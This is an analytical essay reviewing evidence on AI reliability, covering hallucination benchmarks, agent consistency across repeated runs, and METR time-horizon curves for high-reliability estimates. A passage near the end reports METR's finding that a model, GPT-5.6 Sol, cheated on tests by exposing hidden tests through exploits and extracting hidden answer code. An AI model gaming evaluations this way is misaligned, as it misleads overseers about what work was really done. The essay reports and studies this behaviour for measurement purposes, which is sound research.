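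A company's willingness to let its models guess can change from one release to the next. In mid-2025 *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* described overconfidence as a problem specific to OpenAI, because the latest Gemini and Claude models more often declined questions they were unsure about. By November Google's newest model answered almost every question on AA-Omniscience, and a year later its successor abstained more than any other large model in the table.

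The improvement doesn't seem to come from developers training on the test. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and kept others private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differ by only 0.2 points. More recent training data doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on facts first published in 2025.

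The absolute numbers are less useful, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that the best models found difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls the best model's score of 54, on a scale that runs to 100, a far cry from consistent reliability. But most of the missing 46 points are questions that Carbon didn't answer. Each wrong answer loses a point and incurs a one-point penalty, so its errors account for only about nine of the missing points. The article's headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but its sibling, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower hallucination rate of 4%.

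Tests on ordinary conversations would better reflect what users experience, but the developers run them and choose what to disclose. According to AIgazine's report on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, 7.3% of GPT-5's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. These figures are second-hand, and an AI model graded the responses. If they are right, the error rate rose with GPT-5.1 before falling below GPT-5's level with GPT-5.2.

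Astra's system card reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI tested the models on conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. If some of those errors were Sol's, then Sol was tested on questions it had already got wrong, and a new model with the same overall error rate would look better.

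Google told reporters that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon's hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's. Both can be true, since a model may stick closely to documents and still guess from memory. But the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google's safety report on Argon switches between older models for comparison so that Argon always wins. Outside tests therefore deserve more weight.

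### What search changes

The AA-Omniscience results are all for models working from memory. Most products can search the web, which should remove many of these errors by supplying missing facts. Kalai and colleagues note that some models score near 100% on SimpleQA, where every question has a short, findable answer. They expect accuracy on real questions to stay below that, because some depend on unpublished information and others are too ambiguous to answer.

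Jackson and colleagues argue that what a model remembers still matters when it can search. A model that doesn't recognise an acronym won't search for the right thing. A model that misjudges its own knowledge will look up facts it already knows and fail to look up the ones it has wrong.

Their second point can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model searches only when it would otherwise have abstained or given a partial answer, and search produces the right answer 90% of the time. Based on the figures for the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 would go from 68% right to 77%, because it would look up only one question in ten. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly from memory but is better at identifying which ones to look up, so it would go from 59% to 92%.

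In real products, a developer can tell a model to search before every factual answer, which would shrink the gap between the two. Searching takes time and money, so this is practical for a question about a historical date but less so for an agent that relies on hundreds of small facts during a job. An agent that searches only when it is unsure will miss its confident errors, which are the hardest for abstention training to remove.

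### How to settle the question

On the evidence so far, reasoning models of late 2026 hallucinate less than those of early 2025, and the higher hallucination rates of o3 and o4-mini seem to result from how OpenAI trained them. It is still unclear how much of the decline comes from models becoming better at judging what they know, rather than from learning more facts or answering less often.

A test could separate these by making every model answer every question and state its confidence. Testers would then compare error rates on the half of each model's answers that it was most confident in. A model couldn't improve its score by declining questions, so o1's caution would no longer make it look better than o3. Giving the models search would show which errors remain when the facts are available.

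If the share of confident answers that are wrong kept falling for every major developer's models on new questions, hallucination would be shrinking in the sense that matters for unsupervised work. If that share levelled off while abstentions kept rising, developers would be replacing false answers with missing ones. Testing whether reinforcement learning causes these errors would also require training two copies of a large model that differ only in whether wrong answers are penalized. Shi and colleagues compared rewards this way in small models, using unanswerable questions. Doing the same with a frontier model would take the resources of a company like OpenAI or Google.

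## Whether agents succeed consistently on the same task

Researchers who run agents repeatedly on the same task, with the same instructions and files, find that even the strongest agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Most benchmark scores don't show this, because testers usually run each task once and report the share completed.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

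Repeated runs give two different success rates. The share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* runs, which researchers write as pass@k, shows what the agent is able to do. The share that it solves in all *k* runs, written pass^k, shows what a user can count on. If an agent has the same chance *p* of solving a task on every run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

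chance of success every time = *p*ᵏ

Two agents can both score 80% on a benchmark but differ in consistency. If one has an 80% chance of solving each task, then in five independent runs it solves nearly every task at least once, but only 33% of them every time. If the other always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, it solves 80% at least once and the same 80% every time.

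The newest models differ in a similar way. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only nine every time. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. Opus earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and Astra on 23.4%, but a user who gets only one attempt might still prefer Astra.

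An agent can have a stable average score and still be inconsistent on individual tasks. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied less between runs than any other model's, by about 0.4 points, although its results on individual tasks varied the most. Its gains on some tasks cancelled its losses on others. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Of twelve models used to automate medical assessments, several were flawless whenever they finished the job but failed outright on at least one of three runs.

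### How the Princeton study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues, who introduced the division of reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, ran a much broader set of tests using two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and it succeeds only if the final records are correct. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

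Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Runs still differ, partly because servers process requests in groups of varying size, which changes the rounding errors. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers left those at their default settings.

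To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried person, with typos and abbreviations. For example, a question about the population of the French capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They also changed the format of the data that agents received, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and made tools fail at random. To test predictability, they asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished. To test safety, they had GPT-4o check the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

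### Scoring steady failure as consistency

Princeton's score for the consistency of outcomes on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. The version in the first preprint overestimated the variance by a quarter, a mistake that four readers noticed, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software replaced with zero.

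| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The original score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The group's first blog post reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website now shows 0.55 to 0.87, although it also includes newer models and repairs to the tests. The corrected score is slightly too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but over five runs it would average 0.20, because four or five of its results would sometimes match by luck.

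Giving consistent failure a score of 1 makes sense because if an agent always fails at the same tasks, its user can give those tasks to someone else. That isn't possible when the failures change from run to run. The drawback is that scores fall as agents improve from low accuracy, and rise again only once agents usually succeed.

The tracker's figures follow this pattern. The least accurate of its 15 agents completes 17% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The ten agents with accuracy between 28% and 71% score from 0.55 to 0.73, and the four most accurate, at 75% to 80%, score from 0.81 to 0.87. An agent that improved from 17% to 50% accuracy would probably become less consistent but not less useful. The same problem appears in *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test of rebuilding circuits, where GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each got similar scores in its two trials only because both scores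 were close to zero.

An agent can behave consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four models on 200 questions. Models that took the same steps each time were usually more accurate. On the 36 hardest questions, however, models behaved consistently in 61 cases and were wrong in 52 of them.

### What improved and what didn't

The accuracy of the agents' stated confidence improved the most. Princeton's calibration score is one minus the average gap between confidence and success. On the tracker, that gap is 64 percentage points for the lowest-ranked agent and seven for the highest. Claude models were generally the best calibrated. On τ-bench, though, every agent was overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed improvement, which was modest.

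Discrimination improved much less. Princeton measures it as how often an agent was more confident about a successful run than a failed one, so an agent that guessed would score 0.5. The tracker's scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, with 80% accuracy, scores 0.54. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but their plots weaken this claim. If confidence were informative, dropping the least confident runs should raise the success rate of the rest. For most models on τ-bench, this did no better than dropping runs at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

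Calibration is easier to improve than discrimination. An agent can be well calibrated by reporting its average success rate for every task, but to discriminate it has to detect what is different about the tasks it gets wrong. τ-bench may also be too small to measure discrimination well, since an agent that succeeds on 80% of its 130 runs has only 26 failures, many of them on the same few tasks.

Agents also got better at following rules. In the tracker, the lowest-ranked agent followed the rules on 67% of tasks, and the most accurate agent did so on 99%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

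Consistency barely improved. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest entries in the tracker, were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the time and money they used varied a lot on GAIA. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), by contrast, six models usually chose the same tools in the same order across 1,140 runs on 19 tasks, varying only the details they passed to the tools. Unlike variation in these details, variation in the choice and order of tools predicted failure. The clarity of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did, so some inconsistency that testers attribute to models may come from vague instructions.

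Agents coped well with faulty tools and changes of format, but the test of faulty tools was mild. In the published procedure, 20% of calls failed at first, but the software then retried up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and finally 70% chance of recovery, so a fault would have reached the agent on only about 2% of calls. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. This may be because τ-bench allows only a few kinds of action, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start the wrong search and build on what it finds.

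### How the researchers could be wrong

Rabanser and colleagues concede that their choice of measures involved judgment, that very high accuracy might make unpredictable failures tolerable, and that reliability could be improving quickly, only less quickly than accuracy. How slow the progress looks depends on the scale. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and even the lowest-ranked agent on the tracker gets 0.69, despite completing only 17% of tasks. That is 0.31 short of a perfect score, while the highest-ranked agent is 0.13 short, a 2.4-fold difference. Their failure rates are 83% and 25%, a 3.3-fold difference. Measured by cuts in the shortfall, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than it appears to on a chart of the raw scores.

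An agent could score 100% and still fail half its tasks, as long as it always solved the same half, in the same way and at the same cost, and correctly predicted which half. So even if the straight-line projection to 100% in three years were right, it would be little help in working out when agents could work unsupervised. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a testing scheme that draws on the Princeton measures, testers report each measure separately instead of combining them into one score, and they set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

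### Whether larger models vary more

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. If they are right, scaling won't make agents consistent, and developers will have to work on consistency separately.

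The study can't establish how model size affects consistency. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, so the researchers compared product tiers, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude Sonnet 4, which also differ in age and training. Small models also fail more often, which can raise their consistency scores because the measure counts repeated failure as consistent. Temperature settings complicate any comparison with reasoning models, because those models ran with deliberate randomness and the others with almost none.

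If larger models do vary more at zero temperature, the reason is probably that small rounding errors lead them to different solutions, since the errors themselves don't seem to be larger. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much hardware and batching changed the probabilities that Google's Gemma 3 models gave to each token. The changes were about the same in a model with 270 million weights as in one with 12 billion.

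Studies of single questions mostly find the opposite. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave steadier answers when the same problems were put in 15 different wordings. The title calls them "less reliable" because they still failed at easy problems, such as adding two short numbers, while solving much harder ones, and because they often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question. All 32 models predate reasoning models, and how often models decline to answer has since changed a great deal, so the paper is better evidence about how these problems began than about current models.

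Two newer papers also found that larger models are less sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less when the researchers rephrased the question. Long chains of thought improved both accuracy and consistency, though many answers still changed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that differences in wording caused several times more variation in two small models than in larger ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found no consistent relationship between size and the stability of 12 models' beliefs about cities, medicines and word meanings, and models of the same size could differ substantially.

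These results don't carry over directly to agents. A model answering a question has one chance to go wrong, but an agent makes dozens of choices, and a small early difference between two runs can change the choices that follow.

### Steady errors and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what kind of errors models make as they grow and as tasks get longer. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

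error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, such as always choosing the same wrong option, while variance is the part that changes. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

For coding tasks, the researchers used pass-or-fail tests. If a model passes a test on a share *p* of its runs, its average error is 1 − *p*, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). Variance therefore accounts for a share *p* of the error. Across many tests, variance's share of the total error is the chance that a second attempt would pass a test that the first attempt failed. A low share means that the model keeps failing the same tests, so trying again rarely helps.

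Variance made up a larger share of errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held in every setting tested, including those with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were steadier on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, where both kinds of error fell but steady errors fell faster. The researchers call the trend toward more erratic errors noisy.

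A rise in the share of error that comes from variance therefore doesn't mean that a model has become less dependable. When an agent's pass rate on a test improves from 10% to 60%, variance's share of its error also rises from 10% to 60%. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) makes a similar objection with a model whose total error is tiny but comes almost entirely from variance. By this measure, that model would be extremely incoherent, and a rock, which always does the same thing, would be extremely coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied to another argument of this kind that it confused the overall error rate with variance's contribution to it. The two quantities are different, as he says, but a user with one attempt cares about the overall rate, and the split matters mainly to someone deciding how to fix the errors.

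A second critic, in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026), argues that the main experiment is inconclusive because it sorts questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. Hägele and colleagues partly anticipated this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more erratic, although about as accurate. Differences between questions can't explain that, but a model might write more when an attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, the share of error due to variance fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4, which suggests that length itself isn't the main cause.

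### How to test whether consistency follows scale

None of these studies isolates the effect of size on agents. A test of that effect would compare several sizes of one open model family, giving each the same tools and tasks. Using open models would let the testers fix the temperature. Each model would attempt each task about 30 times, and the testers would report separately any tasks it never solved, so that failing every time didn't count in its favour.

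The result would depend on whether, as models grew, the share of tasks they solved every time rose as fast as the share they solved at least once. If it did, consistency would come with scale, and forecasts that extrapolated capability would already include most of the gain. If it rose much more slowly, developers would have to solve consistency as a separate problem. Rerunning the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tasks on each new generation of models would give an early indication, with the 15 tasks that Astra solved every time and the nine that Opus did as the baseline.

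Even thirty runs of a task are too few to show that an agent is highly reliable. An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task could have a true failure rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 successes in a row the upper limit is about 10%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Testers could reach that number by pooling runs on many similar tasks, but they would then learn only the average failure rate, not whether the same few tasks fail each time.

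## How success falls with longer tasks and stricter standards

A forecaster needs to know how an agent's chance of success changes as tasks get longer, and how short a task must be for the agent to complete it 99% of the time. METR's time horizons are the best data on this, but they only go up to 80% success. Estimating a 99% horizon requires extending a curve well beyond the measurements, and the result depends heavily on which curve is used.

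### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which suits times that differ by multiples.

These lengths are rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR pays bonuses for speed and counts only successful attempts, both of which push the lengths down. But METR thinks its lengths probably exceed what an expert would need, because its contractors know less about a task than someone who works on the project daily. When METR has no successful attempts at a task, a researcher estimates the length, as was the case for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to METR's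 announcement of the current suite (2026).

An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the passes and failures:

success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call the shape log-logistic. It is easier to follow in terms of odds, because the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are one to one. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so

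80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a fivefold gap, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. A *β* of 0.6 would make the gap tenfold.

The curve is so flat partly because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, a modest cut in length would raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 80%. Because some short tasks are very hard for models, METR's curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks.

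### Whether the gap is widening

The table shows METR's estimates for several models. The older suite had 170 tasks. The 80% figures for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | current | 3.5 min | 37 s | 6 |
| o3 | older | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
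| Claude Opus 4 | older | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | older | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026 estimate) | current | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | current | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon, as one would expect if capability were improving faster than reliability. The gap seems to have narrowed again with Claude Mythos Preview, although the estimate of its 50% horizon is only a lower bound.

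The change of suite makes the rows harder to compare. When METR moved to the current suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%. A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made every curve slightly too flat, which lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was just under 12 hours, still around ten times its 80% horizon.

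Much of that gap comes from a few failures on easy tasks. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, which shrank the gap to a little over fourfold. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because the curve was steeper without the early failures.

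Errors in the task lengths also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In a note, METR estimates that correcting for them could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, which would shrink a tenfold gap to about sixfold. METR warns that the cut to the 50% horizons could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

In its note, METR also tested which curves best predict results on tasks left out of the fit. The best predictions came from curves with the same slope for all models, which makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for every model. METR's data are therefore too limited to show that the ratio differs between models, let alone that it is growing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When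 we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Three curves and the 99% horizon

The simplest alternative to METR's curve is Ord's constant hazard rate. Under it, the horizon at success rate *p*, as a fraction of the 50% horizon, is

ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

For 80% this gives 0.223/0.693, or about a third. For 99% it gives 0.01005/0.693, or 1/69.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study when parts fail. It adds a shape parameter, *k*, that lets the hazard rate change during a task:

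success on a task of length *t* = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

The scale parameter *s* stretches or shrinks the whole curve. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour. The horizon at success rate *p*, as a fraction of the 50% horizon, becomes

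(ln(1/*p*) / ln 2)^(1/*k*)

Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The 99% horizon is (1/69)^(1/*k*) of the 50% horizon, which is about 1/1,160 when *k* is 0.6 and about 1/110 when *k* is 0.9.

On METR's log-logistic curve, the 99% horizon is *h* × (1/99)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon, because 99% success means odds of 99 to one. With *β* at 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 1/210 of the 50% horizon.

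| Curve | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1/3 | 1/69 | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 0.86 | 1/5 | 1/210 | 5 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1/7 | 1/1,160 | 50 seconds | 20% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves are close together in the middle, where the data are. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic curve for another seven. He estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks, where failure rates are around 0.01%, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

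Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Agents should therefore do better than he had estimated on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on short ones.

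Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve to METR's log-logistic curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. By his figures, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. The gap in the table is about sixfold, and it would shrink to about twofold if the two curves had to agree at 80% as well as 50%. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how each curve fits the middle of the data. Ord thinks much useful work requires 99% reliability, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

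The choice of curve also affects how many times the horizon must double to add a nine of reliability. With *k* at 0.6, each doubling cuts failures on short tasks by only about a third, so one more nine takes 5.5 doublings instead of 3.3.

But the Weibull curve probably shouldn't be taken literally at high success rates either. Hamilton estimated a *k* of about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. With that value, a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would fall below 99% success on any task longer than about half a second. People slip less often than that, so a curve can fit well at middling success rates and still be far off at very high ones.

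One variant in METR's note on modelling assumptions has an error floor. It multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so an agent is expected to fail at least one task in 200, however short the tasks are. Some research on human reliability suggests that people fail at trivial tasks about that often, although METR says it didn't consider the exact figure carefully. This variant predicted the held-out tasks about as well as METR's standard curve. If it were right, the 99% horizon would be less than half as long and there would be no 99.9% horizon. METR's data don't show whether an error floor exists.

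### Whether the hazard rate falls during a task

Hamilton interprets his results to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep making mistakes at a higher background rate. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but *k* showed no relationship with size. If he is right, scaling makes agents fail less often but doesn't make their failure rate drop during a task the way people's does, which would support the worry that agents don't learn on the job.

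Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that horizon data can't support this reading. METR's curve compares different tasks at each length, so it mixes changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 1 per hour. Success is then 64% on one-hour tasks, 34% on four-hour tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks. A single curve fitted to these figures would give a hazard rate of 0.45 per hour in the first hour and about 0.11 per hour between the fourth and the eighth. The rate seems to fall because the hard tasks contribute few successes at longer lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

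Zhao proves that in a standard model of this kind, a Weibull fit with *k* = 0.6 shows only that the true *k* is at least 0.6, so it could be 1 or 2.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is exactly as hard as completing one two-hour task, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the rate falls during a task, the two-hour task is easier, because its second hour is safer than starting afresh. If the rate rises, the two-hour task is harder. A researcher can therefore compare the horizon for succeeding once with the horizon for succeeding twice. They differ by a factor of two if the rate is constant, by more if it falls, and by less if it rises.

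Zhao applied this test to METR's records. For the five frontier models in the older data, the horizons differed by less than a factor of two, which suggests that the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of the same runs, in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than for succeeding once. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

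Agents therefore lose less from having to succeed repeatedly than Ord's original model implies. Zhao offers two explanations. Risk could really build up during a task, or the time a task takes humans could predict its difficulty for an agent so poorly that some tasks are beyond the agent and others are easy for it. The October 2026 reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives evidence of large differences between tasks. If runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success, one model's runs on one task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The observed figure was 83%.

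If differences between tasks explain most of the flat curve, a user who knew which tasks an agent could do would get far more from it than its 99% horizon suggests. That user could safely delegate a few long tasks and would avoid some short ones. But Rabanser and colleagues found weak discrimination in current agents, which makes it hard to identify the tasks they can do.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families, measuring length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, and it declined in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and task family. The paper notes that models may fail longer tasks for reasons other than length, so the decline alone is weak evidence about the cause.

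### Longer tasks, judgment and cheating

By the spring of 2026 METR's suite no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the best models, and METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a slightly slower doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. Faisal doesn't state the success rate behind the one-week figure, and the article is third-hand, so it is better evidence that task length has kept growing than of how long a task models can now complete.

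*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty changes little between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The paper's alternative curves predicted better than the shared-slope version of METR's curve on all 12 measures. The paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but it argues that there is no guarantee that the relationship between human time and difficulty will stay the same beyond the present 30 hours.

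The models designed evaluations that METR staff judged useless, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

Results on work tasks from outside METR are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

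Cheating is another problem for the measurements. In its June summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to improve a score. In one task, Sol submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

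METR normally uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, then has several people review the flagged ones and settle the final scores. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs at some length, and a quarter of those passes are cheating. If the testers count the cheating runs as failures, the success rate is 45%, and on METR's curve with *β* at 0.86 the estimated horizon halves. If they discard those runs, the success rate is 53% and the horizon falls by about 28%. An employer would probably want the lower estimate, since an agent that games a test hasn't done the work.

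### OpenAI's own research tasks

Companies can also measure how often agents succeed at the jobs their staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the horizons, using METR's curve and the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The estimated 50% horizon was about 51 minutes in March and about 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The estimated 80% horizon was about 13 minutes in March and about 16 minutes in October. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. The ratio between them doubled, from four to eight.

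The 80% horizon is a fragile estimate because it relies on extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and the gap would have widened only from fourfold to fivefold. A slightly worse result on long tasks makes the curve steeper, which raises the predicted success rate on short ones.

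Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI's figures. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about both how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving.

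The 33-fold gap depends partly on extrapolation. Naam estimates the benchmark figure with a rule of thumb that 80% horizons double with every five points on Epoch's capability index, and applies it to models newer than any in METR's original chart. The 80% horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times the OpenAI figure. Naam notes that researchers had already estimated that METR's lengths and an expert's time differ by up to tenfold. METR's own caveats would therefore explain much of the 12-fold gap, but the rest of the 33-fold gap would be harder to explain.

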